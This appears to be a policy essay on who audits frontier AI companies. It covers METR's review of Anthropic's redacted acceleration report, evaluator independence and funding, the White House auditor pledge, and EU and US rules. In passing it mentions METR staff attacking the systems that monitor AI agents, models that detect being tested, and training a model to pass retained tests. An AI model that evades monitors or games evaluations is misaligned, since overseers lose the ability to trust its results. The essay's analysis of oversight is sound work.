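The public version of the August report subtly understated the speed-up. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the private version. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2", while Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the speed-up could plausibly be above two overall. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator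 implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

An auditor who checked each sentence for literal truth might have passed the public version, since 1.97 is less than 2. METR could object because it had read both versions and asked what a reader would conclude. Five days later, in an amended filing for its planned stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. METR's review may have influenced the timing, but the filing doesn't establish that.

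### The missing evidence

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from both November documents. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. In the acceleration assessment, METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The removed material included intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

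Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. That is a reasonable concern, since a report on the dangers of faster AI research would do harm if it helped competitors speed up their own. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and Anthropic decided what to remove. Readers can't tell which motive explains any particular redaction.

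The redactions also weaken METR's incentive to be careful. In Strulovici's more hopeful model, checkers stay honest because somebody else can examine the same evidence later. The public can't examine the redacted evidence, and METR acknowledges that people have to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get a report at all, but suggests that Congress subpoena the full version. Members of Congress would need expert help to interpret it, and many of the qualified experts work at METR or at AI companies.

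Partway through the work, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion. Anthropic could decline individual requests too, though Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models. If someone at Anthropic had reported a wrong benchmark score for one of them, METR could have caught the error only by noticing that the score conflicted with other evidence.

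### Who could check METR

METR avoids the arrangement that went wrong in Gujarat, where factories paid their own auditors. It is funded by donations and states that it has never accepted funding from AI companies. It also refuses donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It does accept large amounts of free computing from the companies as tokens, the units in which they sell use of their models. According to METR's *Updates* page, it raised commitments of around $71 million in six months of 2026, so no single company could cut off its funding.

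A company can still refuse to let METR back in. METR says its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An evaluator can't work without access, so the threat of losing it may be nearly as effective as the threat of losing a fee. Publicity limits this threat, because a company that shut out a well-known evaluator after a critical report would have to explain why.

Several of METR's donors give money mainly because they worry about catastrophe from AI. There is little evidence that this makes METR lean towards alarming conclusions, since it has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk from particular models was low.

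People move between auditors and the companies they audit, as they did between the PCAOB and KPMG. One member of the November team had talked to Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This was much better than the KPMG case, which involved a stolen list, but disclosure only covers conflicts that people admit to, and anyone on the team might be hoping for a future job offer without saying so.

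METR is also a target in the sense Ditz and colleagues described. In 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public models, and later probed its systems. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information. It will hold more secrets worth stealing as its access to companies grows.

METR has run adversarial tests of AI companies' oversight systems, but nobody has publicly run such a test on METR. In March 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents and found several new weaknesses. In October, METR reported a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, carried out with someone from Redwood Research, a safety research group. An equivalent test of METR might involve giving its evaluators company records with a few planted misstatements and counting how many they caught.

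A simpler option would be a back-check, in which a second team receives the same private evidence, writes down its own estimate before reading METR's, and publishes whether the two agreed. The November work took about 27 person-weeks. Even at an assumed $500,000 a year for each evaluator, that is roughly $265,000 of labour, which either Anthropic or METR's donors could easily afford. It would be harder to find a second team that is competent, that Anthropic would trust with its secrets, and that didn't learn its methods from METR.

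Anthropic already works with other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Its stated criteria rule out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. In December 2025, Accenture announced a large partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude to Accenture's business clients. The partnership does not necessarily make Accenture dependent on Anthropic, but it gives the firm a reason to want Claude to look safe. Several evaluators who each study a different risk would also not be checking one another's work. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, who heads policy at Hugging Face, wants repeatable tests as well as access. A second evaluator would need repeatable tests to check the first one's results.

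### Six companies promise to hire auditors

Anthropic began outside evaluation by its own choice. On 29 September 2026, six companies promised it in a voluntary agreement with the White House on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* refers to four layers of oversight, which appear to be internal controls, internal audit, external audit and scrutiny by the company's board. The White House was considering whether to give the agreement legal force.

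This design has the same layers of oversight as the invented medicines company, and the same weak point. The first two layers and the last belong to the company, and the company hires the third. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up part of the deal as "police yourselves".

In December the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) will hire outside auditors by 31 December, with deadlines for control standards and board reviews to follow in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Reuters reported that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will therefore choose their auditors a month before the standards are due, and could learn which auditors take a strict view of controls before the standards are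 settled.

When a company promises to hire an auditor, it chooses the auditor and usually pays for the audit. The promise doesn't make anyone responsible for accrediting that auditor or repeating a sample of the work. Anthropic describes the pledge as one to partner with independent auditors or evaluators, which allows for unpaid ones such as METR. Another company could keep the same promise by paying a firm that hopes to sell it other services. Outsiders would struggle to tell the two arrangements apart unless the companies published the terms, as METR does.

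### What a law can add

Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. A developer can't drop a legally required audit when it becomes inconvenient, but the audit's value will still depend on who picks the auditor and what the auditor is allowed to examine.

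If METR is right that Anthropic now progresses twice as fast as it used to, an annual audit will also often describe systems the company has already replaced. The auditor could still examine things that change more slowly, such as whether the company follows its own procedures for deciding on a release. METR's November dispute was partly about such a procedure.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has detailed rules on auditor independence. Very large online platforms must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor may not sell the platform related non-audit services in the 12 months before or after the audit, or accept a fee that depends on the result. The platform must change auditors after ten consecutive years. However, the platform still chooses its auditor, so an auditor who wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient.

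For the most capable AI models, the EU relies on its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for severe risks, unless the model is similar to one already known to be safe enough or the company has searched for evaluators and found none. A company can search, for example, through a public call open for 20 business days.

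The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but it rewards companies for offering unattractive terms. If a company offers two weeks of poor access and reserves a veto, good evaluators may decline. The company can then go ahead without them, with the mild penalty of having to treat its own results as less certain.

The code is stronger on keeping tests secret. Signatories may not store or analyse an evaluator's test runs without permission, so they can't use one audit to prepare for the next. This matters more for AI than for most products because a developer that kept the tests could train its next model to pass them, and some models can already detect that they are being tested.

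The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the companies. It can demand information and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can fine the developer, but not a careless evaluator. The AI Office also pays METR for technical help under a contract that provides a small part of METR's income. If the office ever had to judge METR's work, it would be judging one of its own advisers, perhaps using methods METR had suggested.

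Another approach is to license the auditors. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019) proposed that governments license private regulators and require each AI company to hire one. The government would set the results it wanted and withdraw the licence of any regulator that failed to deliver them. Later proposals for *independent verification organisations* are similar. Because the company chooses and pays its regulator, the system works only if the government notices when a regulator is lenient, as in Bova et al.'s scheme.

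Some versions offer companies legal protection in return for certification. An early 2025 draft of California's SB 813 would have helped certified developers defend against injury lawsuits. That would encourage companies to seek certification, but it would also give them more reason to choose a lenient certifier. Lawsuits expose failures that certifiers missed, so discouraging them weakens a check that is independent of certifiers.

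### Proposals for a top layer

Before these laws, few people knew who the auditors were. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini made the first broad survey of the field. They catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audited algorithms or did closely related work, collected 152 anonymous survey responses and interviewed ten leading figures. They found that claims to have audited a system were hard to verify because there was no agreed definition of an audit.

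They recommended compulsory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings so that other experts could review them, and a formal evaluation of auditors, perhaps leading to accreditation. They also wanted the people most likely to be harmed to take part. The redactions at Anthropic show how hard disclosure has become. Auditors who test a hiring tool for racial bias can often publish their evidence, but those who examine how a company speeds up AI research may not be able to.

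*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu, Honigsberg and Ho, 2022) examines how to design such a system, drawing on audits in finance, health and environmental regulation. It concludes that audits alone are unlikely to hold developers to account, and that the surrounding institutions need as much attention. It focuses especially on outsiders who have no contract with the company, such as journalists and academics. Companies have the least financial influence over these outsiders but also give them the least access. Accreditation could make it harder for a company to justify turning away a qualified outsider, but it would also give the accreditor the power to exclude awkward critics.

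David Manheim and colleagues argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024) that writing standards once is worse than insufficient, because AI changes quickly and competing standards let companies choose the easiest. They propose a permanent board to keep revising both the standards and the auditing methods. This would address the odd timing of the Accord, in which auditors come before standards. But if the board's experts had worked at the companies, they might write standards that the companies already met, and without such experts the board might not understand the systems. Any gap in the standards would also recur in every audit, as in the peer evaluations of Europe's accreditation bodies.

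*Public vs Private Bodies* (2024), by Merlin Stein and colleagues, compares nine auditing regimes in other industries. It recommends that public bodies take a direct part in safety-critical AI audits, especially those that need access to a model's internal workings, because the possible harm is great, the information is sensitive, and a company's claims are expensive to verify. Private firms could do the other audits, such as those of governance and security, under public supervision.

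Public auditors solve the payment problem and much of the access problem, since a government can compel companies to provide what METR has to request. Public auditors could also read evidence that Anthropic won't publish and decide for themselves whether a redaction was justified. But a government that wants its companies to win a race may prefer auditors who don't slow them down, and it can replace the ones who do. The recent history of the PCAOB is a warning about this risk.

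*Frontier AI Auditing*, a January 2026 paper by Miles Brundage and colleagues, proposes four *AI Assurance Levels* that grade audits by how thorough they are rather than by who conducts them. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest is continuous verification that should hold up even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor. Readers can use the level to judge how much a favourable opinion is worth. METR's lightweight October review and its eleven-week investigation both concerned the same August report, and a grade on each would have made the difference in thoroughness clear to anyone who didn't read the notes on method.

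Someone has to award the grades. If auditors grade their own audits, they will be tempted to round up, and companies will be tempted to advertise the grade without its conditions. At the top level, the auditor must also know how a capable company would deceive an audit. It is unclear whether anyone knows this yet, and the people most likely to know work at the companies.

### Too few auditors

All of these designs need competent auditors, and there aren't many. METR's website lists about 25 technical staff, and six people from METR now work inside Anthropic. If each of the six Accord companies wanted a team of that size, they would need 36 evaluators in total, not counting any second teams to check the first ones. Stein and colleagues estimate that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the EU or the United States could need hundreds of employees.

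*The situation we are in* quotes a statement describing METR and similar organisations as "woefully under-resourced" for the pace of AI development. They struggle to build tests fast enough, read companies' safety claims, and carry out all the assessments companies and governments request. The money METR raised in 2026 would pay for about 140 person-years at the rate assumed above, so skilled people seem to be scarcer than funds. AI companies can offer them far more than a nonprofit can.

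Evaluators disagree about whether to charge. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), from the safety organisation Apollo Research, argues that evaluators should be paid fairly, as auditors are in larger and better established industries. Donations may not cover dozens of audits a year, and a field of volunteers would probably stay small. The six companies could instead pay into a common fund like Gujarat's, though there may be too few evaluators to assign them by lottery.

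A shortage of qualified audit firms also makes it harder for regulators to discipline them. A regulator can ban a bad firm when there are 40 qualified ones, but it will hesitate when there are only three, and those firms will know it is reluctant.

### Distrust as a rule of design

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux assumes that overseers will fail. They may lack competence or have bad incentives. The EU AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems, but Laux argues that it gives too little detail about how to make these overseers effective. Democracies deal with the same problem in their officials, so Laux borrows six principles from democratic theory: officials should give reasons, serve for limited periods, decide collectively, hold limited powers, answer to courts and others for what they do, and act transparently.

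Laux meant these principles for people who oversee a particular AI system, but they carry over fairly well to outside auditors. Limited terms would help with METR's team at Anthropic, whose members share an office with the people they assess and may come to see them as colleagues. Collective decisions make it harder to buy a verdict, although Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges suggest that similar members may talk each other out of a correct minority view. None of the six principles requires a perfect person at the top, but somebody has to enforce the terms and hear the complaints.

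The principle that overseers should answer to courts is the least developed in AI auditing. Under American securities law, an accountant who agrees to be named in a share prospectus as having certified the accounts can owe investors compensation if those accounts are materially false, unless the accountant can show that they investigated reasonably. An evaluator that publishes a review of an AI company's safety on its own website faces no comparable liability, though a careless review could damage its reputation and perhaps drive away donors.

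Copying the accountants' rule would be difficult. A nonprofit could not pay for the damage from a catastrophe, and heavy penalties might drive away the few good evaluators. Bova et al. propose recovering the fee, but this would not penalize an evaluator who charged none. A court would also struggle to decide whether an evaluator had been unreasonable to judge the risk low, particularly if most of the evidence was secret.

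A narrower liability looks more workable. An evaluator could be liable for claiming to have run a test it never ran, for hiding a conflict of interest, or for leaving out a finding because the company objected. Records can establish whether an evaluator did any of these things, provided the company doesn't control the records.
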